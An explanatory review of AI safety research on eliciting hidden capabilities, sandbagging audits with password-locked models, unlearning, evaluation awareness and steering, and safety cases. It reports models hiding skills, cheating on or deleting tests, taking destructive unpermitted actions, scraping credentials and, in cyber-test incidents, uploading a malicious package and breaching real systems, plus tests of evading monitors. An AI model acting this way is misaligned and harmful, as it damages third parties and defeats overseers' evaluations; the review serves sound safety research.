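A capability is something a model can do. A latent capability is something it can do under some prompt, or after light training, but doesn't do by default. Propensity is how often a model does something under stated conditions without being forced to. A model that has learned to refuse requests for hate speech may almost never write it but still be fully able to.

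In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) say that a model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers across a representative set of inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A prompt is unreasonable if it supplies the skill itself. For example, a reasonable prompt can ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but it can't include a French–English dictionary. By this definition, it is hard to show that a model lacks a capability, because nobody can try every reasonable prompt.

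### Would the model succeed if it tried?

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt an old idea from the philosophy of human abilities. On their account, a model can do X if there are some conditions, such as a particular prompt, under which it reliably succeeds at X when it tries. A model counts as "trying" to do X if aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which doesn't require it to have intentions.

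Testers can change the input to check whether a model is using a capability. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" because it is adding, changing 23 to 24 should change the answer, but writing "plus" instead of "+" should not. A model that has just read "Whatever I ask, output 57" also gives the right answer, but it would give the same answer for 24 + 34. Harding and Sharadin would have testers discard such outputs and score only the real attempts.

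On this account, a prompt can raise a score in two ways. Worked examples can get a model to attempt the right task, while step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed at a task it is already attempting. Safety training, on the same account, mostly makes a model attempt harmful tasks less often without removing its ability to do them.

The account is less clear about a model that would succeed if it tried but never tries. Harding and Sharadin imagine safety training so thorough that no prompt ever produces hate speech. We would probably say that such a model had lost the ability, even if it would still succeed if it tried. They suggest adding a requirement that the model has some realistic probability of trying.

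A model that succeeds only after fine-tuning, meaning further training on a smaller set of examples, is an even harder case to judge. Harding and Sharadin count the fine-tuned model as a different model, because there is no sharp line between adjusting a model and training a new one from its weights. Its success therefore doesn't directly show that the original had the ability, but they accept it as indirect evidence if the fine-tuning took very little computation. That seems right, and for safety the indirect evidence often matters more than the definition, since anyone who can obtain a model's weights can fine-tune it too.

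### Elicited or taught?

Suppose a model fails a test, trains on some examples and then passes. The training may have elicited a skill that was already there or taught a new one, and the scores before and after can be identical in the two cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much the model had to absorb from the examples:

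EDL = sum over examples i = 1 to n of [ℓ(i) − L]

Here ℓ(i) is the surprisal of the right answer to example i, measured just before the model trains on that example, and L is the final model's average surprisal on new examples. Suppose two models start at chance on four-option questions, which is 2 bits per question, and end at 0.1 bits. One drops to 0.1 bits after a single example, so its EDL is 1.9 bits. The other stays at 2 bits for the first 50 examples and then drops, so its EDL is 95 bits, which means it had much more to learn.

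*Bits That Count* reports that when training brings out a skill the model already has, a few bits in a single example can often be enough to reach a large fraction of the model's maximum performance. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and its fine-tuned version. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits, or about 200 typed characters, which seems too little to contain a complicated skill.

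A few examples could teach a model a simple skill. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on a four-option biology test, where guessing would score 25%. A model could pick up that rule from a handful of examples without knowing or learning any biology. So success after a few examples is good evidence of elicitation only if the skill is too complicated for those examples to teach.

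To check whether training revealed a skill or taught it, testers can give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. Testers can also check whether the original model improves on questions that the training examples could not have helped with, and look inside it for signs that training reconnected an existing circuit.

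### Skills behind a password

To find out how well elicitation works, researchers need models known to have a hidden skill. Greenblatt and colleagues made some by training models to imitate a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The models' answers with the password show that they have the skill. The researchers then tried to elicit it without the password.

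For coding, maths and explaining errors in code, a single demonstration of a good answer was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations were not much better than four. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model far less to learn from than a page of code. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, the locked model did better than that model but often fell well short of its own performance with the password.

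The skill also came back in areas that the demonstrations did not cover. Training on one branch of maths unlocked the others, and training on maths improved coding and vice versa, even when each had its own password. It is hard to explain these gains as the demonstrations teaching the model new skills. In another check, the locked model was trained on answers from the weak model it was already imitating. Its accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks, presumably because any further training loosened the lock.

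Sometimes testers have no good demonstrations but can recognise a good answer. Greenblatt and colleagues tried rewarding the locked models for correct answers, which worked only if the models sometimes gave one. The method worked for coding but much less well for maths, where the locked models imitated a weak model that was very bad at the task. When the locked model instead imitated random text, it gave no correct answers to reward.

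All of these models had learned the skill before they learned to hide it, so the lock may have been superficial. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore trained small transformers from scratch to apply chains of simple functions, with the lock in place throughout. Unlocking these models took two to four times as many examples, but that was still not many. A more serious limitation is that the researchers had usually just trained the main models to be good at the hidden skill, which may have made it unusually easy to bring back.

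### The sandbagging audit games

Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared ways of eliciting skills from password-locked models. They too found that fine-tuning on a few examples was effective, according to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). But in such experiments the researchers know that the model has a hidden skill. Taylor and colleagues, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could tell which models were hiding one.

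A red team prepared five models. Two hid skills unless given a password, and the other three were honest. Two of the honest models had odd habits meant to arouse suspicion. A blue team spent 160 person-hours examining the models without training them, then had 80 more in which it could train them. The last two columns give the blue team's confidence that each model was hiding something.

| Model | What it really was | Without training | With training |
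|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Hid skills on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Hid skill at computer security puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a small model padded to look large | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Its confidence figures are probably exaggerated, because to win it had to report at least 90% confidence that a model was hiding something when it was, and at most 50% when the model was honest. Still, after the first phase the team said Cedar was the only model it was confident should be deployed.

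Cedar was hard to catch because it imitated a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. This imitation would also be a problem for Harding and Sharadin's check of whether a model is trying. The weaker model does attempt the questions, and its answers change when the questions do, so an imitation of it would look like a real attempt that failed. Harding and Sharadin's account still correctly counts Cedar as having the capability, because Cedar succeeds with the password, but a tester without the password would have no way to know that it does.

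Prompting did not expose Cedar either. When the blue team tried different prompts, Cedar improved less than the honest Yew did. But after training on one correct demonstration from the test itself, Cedar matched or exceeded its performance with the password on every task. The blue team ran out of time to try this on Oak's security puzzles. When Taylor and colleagues did so afterwards, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

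However, the password raised Oak's score by only 13 points. The other 22 or so points might reflect skill that the demonstration taught or skill that even the password had not brought out. Honest models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on hard science questions, and one demonstration of tic-tac-toe took most models close to a perfect score. The tic-tac-toe opponent always played the same way, so the demonstration taught models to win by giving them moves to copy.

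Transfer between tasks was also an unreliable sign of whether a model was hiding something. Training Cedar on one science question raised its score on the security puzzles by 17 points, but an honest reference model also improved across tasks. Oak, which hid only one skill, showed almost no transfer. The blue team had trained Oak on other tasks, seen no improvement on the security puzzles and wrongly concluded that it was honest.

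Taylor and colleagues conclude that removing sandbagging may be easier than detecting it. Removing it may be enough for judging how dangerous a model is, since testers mainly need to know what the model can do once trained. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches. Testers can prompt a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, or they can fine-tune the model for the specific dangerous task. Cedar is a reason to prefer fine-tuning, and any argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous should depend on which approach the testers used.

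Fine-tuning can also fail to reveal a capability. Taylor and colleagues trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, but this recovered nothing. The same method had worked for Hofstätter and colleagues, whose training data was often much closer to the test. For skills beyond those of human experts, nobody may be able to write a correct demonstration to train on. And a model that hides a skill deliberately could perform well wherever it detects training and keep hiding it elsewhere. Password-locked models follow a fixed rule, so they can't show how likely that is.

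### Signs of a hidden skill inside the model

The blue team also used deception probes, which gave higher readings on Cedar across many tasks. The readings fell when Taylor and colleagues supplied the password. But the probes also fired on Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to rely on them. Even a perfect probe would show only that hiding a skill leaves a detectable trace, not that the hiding depends on that trace.

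After the game, Taylor and colleagues tried adding random noise to the models' weights. Noise contains no information about a task, so a real improvement would suggest that the model already had the skill. The best accuracy at any noise level averaged 1.094 times the normal accuracy on tasks where a model was hiding skill, and 1.038 times on tasks where it was not. But picking the best of several noisy results tends to push this ratio above 1 by luck alone, and the difference between the two kinds of task was not consistent enough to identify the models that were hiding skill.

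Testers could get more direct evidence by finding the circuit that does the task when the password is present, then checking whether the retrained model relies on the same components. O'Brien and colleagues quote Jain and colleagues (2023), who concluded that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's existing capabilities, which is why further training can revive them so quickly. If so, the locked model should still contain the original circuit.

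*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes a way to look for the attention heads involved without knowing the password. The tester writes the first words of the locked model's answer, which partly restores the skill, and compares the model's activity with and without those words. Some of the heads that differ may only be responding to the added words, so the comparison gives a list of candidates. Restoring the skill by intervening on the candidates would be better evidence, provided the same intervention did not also help a model that lacks the skill.

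### Unlearning and never having learned

Developers use unlearning to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. When the model's test scores fall afterward, testers still need to find out whether the knowledge is gone or only hidden.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids teaching the answers again. They made a model unlearn a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of historical events, then retrained it on 628 of them and tested it on another 157. Knowing the date of one event hardly helps with another, so if the untrained facts came back, they must still have been in the weights. The score was

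recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after retraining

Most of the knowledge from the original training survived all three unlearning methods tested. The recovery rate was at least 88% when the methods were set to do little damage to other knowledge. This rate somewhat overstates how much survived, because guessing among four options also earns marks. If the original model scored 80%, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 70.4%, which keeps about 83% of the original's margin over guessing.

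As a control, Deeb and Roger used invented people with random birthdays. A model that had never seen these birthdays reached only 31.2% after the same kind of retraining, so the retraining taught almost nothing about the people in the test. When models had learned the birthdays in a short extra round of training and then unlearned them, recovery was high after one unlearning method but below 35%, little better than guessing, after the other two. Tests that use recently added facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it is.

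Deeb and Roger also tested a model in which they knew where the facts were stored. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn some of them by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83%. The layers that had learned the birthdays did not change during unlearning, so the unlearning could only have hidden the facts.

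A failure to recover facts would be weaker evidence, because a method might hide each fact differently. The test also works only for separate facts. Nobody can divide a skill such as coding into independent parts, so retraining on some of it would teach the rest.

O'Brien and colleagues compared models with hidden knowledge to models that never acquired it. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after removing documents related to biological threats from the training text. The comparison models were trained on the full text and then put through circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics.

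| Test | Circuit breaking | Filtered training text |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on unrelated Wikipedia text | Knowledge soon returns | No change |
| Retrain on text about the removed topics | Knowledge returns much sooner | Resists for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens |
| Put a passage with the answer in the prompt | Still answers badly | Answers well |
| Retrain on the topics and supply the passage | Answers well | Answers well |

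The Wikipedia result is especially clear evidence that the circuit-broken models still had the knowledge, because the unrelated text contained almost nothing about biological threats. The filtered models give a rough idea of how much training it takes to teach the knowledge rather than revive it.

The filtered models lacked the facts but could still use them when a passage supplied them. This doesn't count as having the capability under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, because the passage plays the same role as the dictionary in their translation example. But a model with a search tool can find such passages itself, so a developer that plans to provide a search tool should test the model with it.

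### How far do ordinary scores understate ability?

Most underestimates happen without any hiding by the model and may simply result from a poor prompt, too few tools or too few attempts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls the shortfall an elicitation gap. It cites a 2024 finding by the evaluator METR that, on certain agentic tasks, differences in elicitation changed the results much more than differences between model versions did. A low score in an academic paper can therefore reflect the test as much as the model, particularly if the paper doesn't describe the elicitation.

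*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that testers looking for the limit of a model's ability should look at its best performance instead of its average. They should also help the model past obstacles unrelated to the skill, such as a website's check for robots. The paper warns that benchmarks can also overstate ability, because developers train models on similar tasks and some scoring rules reward guessing.

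Testing a model many times on the same problem can reveal a capability that a single attempt would miss. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defines capability by the probability of success, and distinguishes tasks that a model will almost never solve from those it solves reliably. Many tasks fall in between. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a single attempt will usually fail, but 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one solution.

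*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates how much capability benchmarks miss when they test one model once. Across 21 models and 16 benchmarks, choosing the best model for each question led to 54% fewer errors than always using the top model, and also choosing the best of repeated attempts led to 82% fewer. These figures assume a perfect judge choosing among all the models' answers, so they don't show that any one model has that much hidden capability.

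A perfect judge also makes lucky guesses look like ability. Ten random guesses at a four-option question, for example, have a 94% chance of including the right answer. *The Capability Frontier* corrects for this. A rare success is still useful on a coding problem, because a user can run each program and keep the one that works, but on a multiple-choice question the user needs some way to recognise the right answer without already knowing it.

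## Does recognising a test change how a model behaves?

Password-locked models show a skill only when the password is present. A model that can tell a safety test from ordinary use could similarly behave well during tests and worse otherwise. Its test results would then be a poor guide to its behaviour in deployment.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. A model's good behaviour may not depend on this recognition, just as the four-signal network's output does not depend on signal C.

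### Suppressing the recognition

To check whether recognising a test changes how its models behave, Anthropic steers them away from that recognition during safety tests. It had reason to check because it had found a dramatic increase in evaluation awareness on alignment tests while training Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The researchers write pairs of prompts that differ in whether they describe a test. In one pair, from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the assistant is either "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation with a user" or simply having a conversation with a user. Subtracting the activations on the second prompt from those on the first gives a direction v. The researchers then rerun the safety tests with

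h′ = h − 0.1v

where v has about the length of an average activation. They chose 0.1 because stronger steering began to produce garbled or otherwise strange outputs.

As a control, they did the same with directions from unrelated sentence pairs, such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". As with the random directions in amnesic probing, only an effect larger than the control's counts as evidence.

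This edit subtracts the same amount from every activation, whereas erasure removes only as much of a direction as the activation contains. Suppose an activation's reading along the test direction is 0.04, on a scale where 0 is neutral. Subtracting 0.1 moves it to −0.06, past neutral and towards the prompts about an ordinary conversation. The experiment may therefore show how a model behaves when its activations indicate that the situation is real, which could differ from how it behaves when they don't indicate either way.

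### What suppression did to Opus 4.6

Anthropic tried four directions on Opus 4.6. Two came from a varied set of prompts about evaluation, one from the pair about testing and conversation, and one from contrasting fictional scenarios with real ones. Anthropic measured their effects mainly in automated audits, in which another AI model tests the target in many scenarios.

Suppressing the testing-and-conversation direction made Opus 4.6 mention tests less often and moderately increased its misaligned behaviour. The other three directions and the controls had much smaller effects on both. With the testing-and-conversation direction suppressed, Opus 4.6 misbehaved more than an unsteered Opus 4.5 but less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5.

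| Behaviour | Result when Anthropic suppressed the direction |
|---|---|
| Helping users with misuse, obeying harmful system prompts | Largest increases |
| Self-preservation and power-seeking, unprompted deception | Smaller increases |
| Blackmail, framing someone for a crime, sabotaging research | Stayed near zero |
| Helping to deceive a user, flattering users | Stayed near zero |
| Answering questions on laboratory biology | No significant change |

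The biology result is some evidence that suppression doesn't cause misbehaviour simply by impairing the model. An impaired model should also get more biology questions wrong, and Opus 4.6 did not. But the audits require other skills that the biology questions don't test, such as keeping track of a long conversation with a manipulative user.

### Recognising a test or recognising a trick?

Anthropic offers two readings of the increase in misuse. Opus 4.6 may refuse some harmful requests partly because it recognises a test. Real conversations show fewer signs of being a test, so real users would get more help with misuse than the tests suggest. Alternatively, considering whether a conversation is a test may be part of how the model spots attempts at misuse. In that case, suppression removes a defence that would also work against suspicious real users in deployment.

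The results fit the second reading slightly better. The largest increases were in behaviours where the model has to notice that someone else is asking for something harmful. If Opus 4.6 behaved well only when observed, deception and power-seeking should have risen as much, but they rose less.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an audit in which the model played a shopping assistant for a fictional darknet market and a user asked it to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused, citing nuclear proliferation concerns. A tool that describes activations in words produced "safety evaluation context with escalating user manipulation". If the model represents the test and the manipulation together, a direction in its activations meant to capture one will probably capture some of the other.

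Researchers could check how active the direction is during real attempts at misuse. If it is as active there as in the audits, the defence should carry over to deployment. Suppressing it in those conversations would be a weaker check, because subtracting a direction can change behaviour even where the direction was inactive.

The Mythos Preview card repeats the suppression experiment with three new directions. The first contrasts agents that do and do not recognise a test, the second contrasts outputs that are and are not monitored, and the third contrasts agents that do and do not behave differently when observed. Anthropic reports that suppressing all three moderately increased misaligned behaviour, and that the increase was again mainly in help with misuse, but the model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6. Deception scores rose slightly, but no transcript scored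 above 4 out of 10.

The card is inconsistent about which directions mattered. Anthropic attributes the increase to all three, then writes that the "other" evaluation-awareness directions had smaller or nonsignificant effects, without naming the one that stood out. The same sentence appears in the Opus 4.6 card, where it made sense.

Anthropic also ran the experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview. Elsewhere in the card, it reports that the effects of individual features on behaviour often changed as training continued, so the result may not hold for the final version.

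### Reading recognition that the model does not state

A model can recognise a test without writing that it does. To look for this, Anthropic trains a version of the model to take a single activation as input and describe its content in ordinary language. Anthropic first called this tool an activation oracle and later an activation verbaliser.

The researchers applied the verbaliser to Mythos Preview's audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. About 7.6% of the model's turns showed evaluation awareness, most of it unstated, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. The figure was about 0.3% in 465 transcripts of internal Anthropic coding work, so the verbaliser does not flag evaluation awareness indiscriminately. But routine coding differs from an audit in many ways, and Anthropic notes that false readings could be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

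The verbaliser is a capable language model, which creates the same problem as an overly flexible probe. An activation carries a lot of information about the uranium conversation. The verbaliser could infer from this information that the scenario looks like a safety test, even if the original model never did.

Anthropic warns that the verbaliser's descriptions can include invented details. It gives more weight to concepts that recur across many tokens and compares the descriptions with results from other tools. The results agreed only partly. A probe for evaluation awareness correlated weakly with the verbaliser, although both clearly flagged some of the same transcripts. In another case, Mythos Preview deleted a test file despite being told not to modify test files. The verbaliser described reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but the researchers found no matching feature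 in their sparse autoencoder.

Anthropic trusted the verbaliser here because the idea came up so often, and suspected that the autoencoder was too small to have learned the feature. But repetition does little to rule out that the verbaliser inferred a grader from the context, because if it did so at one token, it would probably do so at the next. Anthropic did not test whether the apparent reasoning about a grader affected the deletion.

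The same kind of tool showed that suppression had been incomplete in Opus 4.6. On the blackmail test, the researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the resulting descriptions mentioned an evaluation. Suppression almost eliminated stated awareness, but unstated awareness remained fairly common. So although the model didn't blackmail anyone when awareness was suppressed, this is weak evidence that its restraint doesn't depend on recognising the test.

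This scoring rule probably exaggerates how much awareness remained. If the tool had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a test on each token, it would flag about 39% (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of transcripts in which the model had not recognised a test.

### Newer models

Recognition has become more common since then. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 stated that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models had. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these figures from the system card:

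| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or more out of 10 for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

A score of 6 or more means that internal readings connected the model's recognition of a test to a concrete choice it made. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge assigns the score. These percentages are not comparable with the 7.6% for Mythos Preview, which is a percentage of turns rather than transcripts and includes cases with no demonstrated connection to a choice.

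The post rightly objects that the card gives almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, the recognition changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour. A judge may see signs of test recognition just before a refusal and connect the two, even if the model would have refused anyway. These scores can identify transcripts worth testing, but finding out whether recognition affected the model's choice requires changing the recognition and seeing whether the choice changes.

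One outside experiment changed the prompt instead of the activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, so the result is relevant to both.

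This is direct evidence that a statement about testing can change Fable 5.2's behaviour, and it avoids the unnatural activations that steering can produce. But it comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. The line may also hint that behaviour matters more than the score. Adding a line that asks for honest work without mentioning a test would help separate the two explanations. If it reduced cheating just as much, there would be less reason to think recognising a test was responsible.

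### Emotion directions and misbehaviour

The Mythos Preview card also describes internal states that researchers both read and steered. They built a direction for each emotion concept from the model's activations on stories about characters feeling that emotion. The direction for "peaceful" therefore represents the concept of peacefulness, and the experiments don't depend on whether the model feels anything.

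The researchers collected transcripts of coding sessions in which the model had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files. They cut each transcript just before the destructive action and let an earlier version of Mythos Preview continue from there, with and without steering.

| Direction added | Written deliberation | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Peaceful, relaxed | Less | More |
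| Frustration, paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Perfectionist, cautious, analytical | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. Before destructive actions, readings for positive emotions were higher, and readings for negative emotions and carefulness were lower, than in similar transcripts where the model stopped to think. This agreement makes it more likely that the states affect behaviour at their natural strength.

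Negative emotion directions may affect destructive actions through deliberation. Anthropic suggests that they make the model stop and think, which usually leads it to consider the risks. Researchers could test this by making the model deliberate in every run. If the directions then stopped affecting destructive actions, their effect would probably depend on deliberation.

Another finding in the card seems to conflict with the result that steering towards negative states reduced destructive actions. When Mythos Preview repeatedly failed a task, its readings for desperation rose, then fell once it cheated on the test.

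These findings can both be true, since they concern different behaviours and desperation may not act like frustration or paranoia. The rise and fall in desperation also doesn't by itself show that desperation caused the cheating. Repeated failure could raise the desperation reading and separately make the model more likely to cheat. Still, a developer who suppressed negative emotions in general to prevent cheating might increase destructive actions.

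Suppressing a feature and strengthening it can both make an action less likely. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials for a task and searched another program's memory for them. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search. Suppressing it made the model pursue the task by ordinary means, and strengthening it often made the model refuse. Anthropic thinks the feature both suggests the risky action and marks it as bad, and that the second effect outweighs the first at high strength.

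The evaluation-awareness results call for caution because they come from suppressing the model's recognition of a test at only one steering strength. Trying several strengths, and amplifying recognition as well as suppressing it, would show whether misbehaviour changes steadily with recognition.

### Did the belief in a simulation drive the attacks?

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' task was to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional company's network. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

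In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a security company's live database. Throughout the incident, the model described the internet as a simulation in its written reasoning.

Anthropic had at first explained the attacks largely by this belief. In September it withdrew that explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. (After the incidents, Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low.)

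The researchers tested the explanation on three of the four incidents by restarting the model partway through its transcript, changing the evidence it saw and checking whether it carried on.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system is real | Still acted about 45% of the time, as without them |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating that the host is on the public internet | Never uploaded by the original route |
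| Mythos 5 | A reminder of which systems are in scope | Stopped 90% of the time |
| Mythos 5 | The same reminder, three turns earlier | Stopped 40% of the time |
| Internal research model | None | Stopped 5.5% of the time |
| Internal research model | Real company's name made fictional | Never stopped |
| Internal research model | Reasoning begins by stating that the situation is real | Always stopped |
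| Opus 4.7 | None | Acted against the real company 69% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing a long-established business | Acted 67% of the time |
| Opus 4.7 | A banner forbidding access | Acted 23% of the time, almost always only reading data |

The first row counts against the simple explanation. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload, the added signs made it write that the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but its actions did not change significantly.

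However, a model can write that a target might be real without believing that it is. At one point the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. It lowered the figure to 1–2% when they asked why it was continuing. The added signs may have moved the model only from certainty that it was in a simulation to slight doubt, and the belief that it was probably in one could still have driven the attack.

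The unambiguous line about the public internet stopped the original upload, but it also implied that the host was outside the exercise. The reminder about scope usually stopped Mythos 5 too, even though it contained nothing about whether the internet was real. The model may therefore have responded to the limits of its task. However, in 22% of reruns with the unambiguous line, it looked for a simulated place to upload the package, which is easier to explain if the difference between real and simulated mattered to its choice.

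The task may also have shaped the belief. The researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. Just after committing to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in up to 88% of its answers to follow-up questions. About 180 actions later, this had fallen to around 15%, even though the model had seen more evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and suspects that the model's momentum contributed to it.

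The evidence that belief mattered is stronger for the internal research model. It occasionally stopped, but never when the company was made to look fictional. It always stopped when its reasoning included a statement that the situation was real. A neutral opening stopped it only 14% of the time, so most of the effect came from what the statement said. However, the researchers wrote that statement, not the model. When they instead gave the model unambiguous evidence at an earlier point, it attacked none of the real targets but always began searching for simulated ones.

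Opus 4.7 generally recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise. Evidence that the situation was real had almost no effect on the model's behaviour, but evidence that the model lacked permission had a large effect. Belief in a simulation therefore doesn't explain all the incidents.

Anthropic also looked for signs that Mythos 5's internal state differed from its written reasoning. It used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written explanations. In 19% of the 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, the explanations indicated that something was real. A second tool compared activations with those that typically precede particular words. It found signs of words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions in sentences where the model called the environment simulated, versus 8.2% in matched text.

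These readings are weak evidence of hidden doubt. An explanation that a real payment page has loaded may describe the page without expressing a belief about the whole environment. In answers to follow-up questions, the explanations sometimes described the model as building a justification for continuing, but Anthropic notes that this could describe the argument the model was writing and considers the results inconclusive on their own. The readings also involve no intervention, so even if the model had a hidden doubt, it might not have affected what the model did.

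In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had allowed internet access deliberately, not through a configuration error, in a security challenge that it ran 122 times. UK AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that those 17 came from nine of the model's 43 runs. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute was initially unsure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

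To study the behaviour over more runs, Anthropic built simulated versions of the misconfigured test. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. This is consistent with the model needing to believe the situation was fake before it would act harmfully, but the reasoning could also be a justification for something it would have done anyway. The belief was also correct in these simulations, so acting on it is less worrying than it was on the real internet.

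The newer models concluded less often than the older ones that they were in a simulation. When they did reach that conclusion, they were also less likely to do serious harm, so the belief alone does not determine what a model does.

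## What must a safety case show: that a mechanism is absent, unused or detectable?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge its risk from test results like these. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. They start from a main claim and break it into smaller ones until evidence can support or refute each one.

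A model causes harm only if it can, something leads it to try, and nobody stops it in time. A developer can therefore argue that the model can't do the harm, that it can but doesn't, or that people would notice and stop it. Anthropic (2025) used all three arguments in its *Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4. For each route to catastrophe, the report stated how much reassurance came from the model's limited capabilities, from its goals and propensities, from detection, and from facts specific to that route.

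### The model can't do it

An inability argument has four premises:

1. To cause the harm, the model would have to do certain tasks.
2. The tests are no harder than those tasks.
3. The model fails the tests, even when testers draw out its abilities at least as well as anyone with access could.
4. This will stay true for as long as the case applies.

Goemans and colleagues (2024) wrote a template for such a case about cyberattacks, *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They listed ways a model might contribute to an attack, derived test tasks from each, specified how to run the tests, and linked the results to the claim that the model's abilities posed no unacceptable risk. Developers can no longer easily make this claim about their strongest models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), OpenAI slowed the release of Astra because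 it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities.

The third premise fails if the model has a latent capability. Suppose researchers proved that a model's knowledge of nerve agents plays no part in any answer it gives today. That knowledge would be like signal D in the four-signal network, which is off on ordinary inputs. The proof would not support the premise if a clever prompt could switch the knowledge on. Refusal rates and clean usage logs are irrelevant for the same reason. Relevant evidence includes the model failing at the task even after being fine-tuned on it, and training text that never contained the knowledge. The most common mistake is to treat a failed test as proof of inability without asking how hard the testers tried.

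How hard testers need to try to elicit a skill depends on who has access to the model. A skill that appears only after fine-tuning is a smaller threat if nobody outside the company can fine-tune the model, but then the safety case must also show that the weights are secure. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's account of the company's document, notes that Anthropic's protections against weight theft do not cover sophisticated insiders or states with novel exploits.

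In the pilot, Anthropic argued that Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks needing more than tens of minutes of autonomous work, and that it could not reliably hide what it was doing. In one test, SHADE-Arena, the model had to complete a harmful side task unnoticed while doing an innocent main task. When Opus 4 could reason in writing first, it was completely unable to avoid mentioning the side task. Another test measured whether the model could sabotage rarely enough to escape spot checks but often enough to succeed at least once. Opus 4 did extremely badly under intermittent monitoring, though it was somewhat competent when monitored and unmonitored cases looked obviously different.

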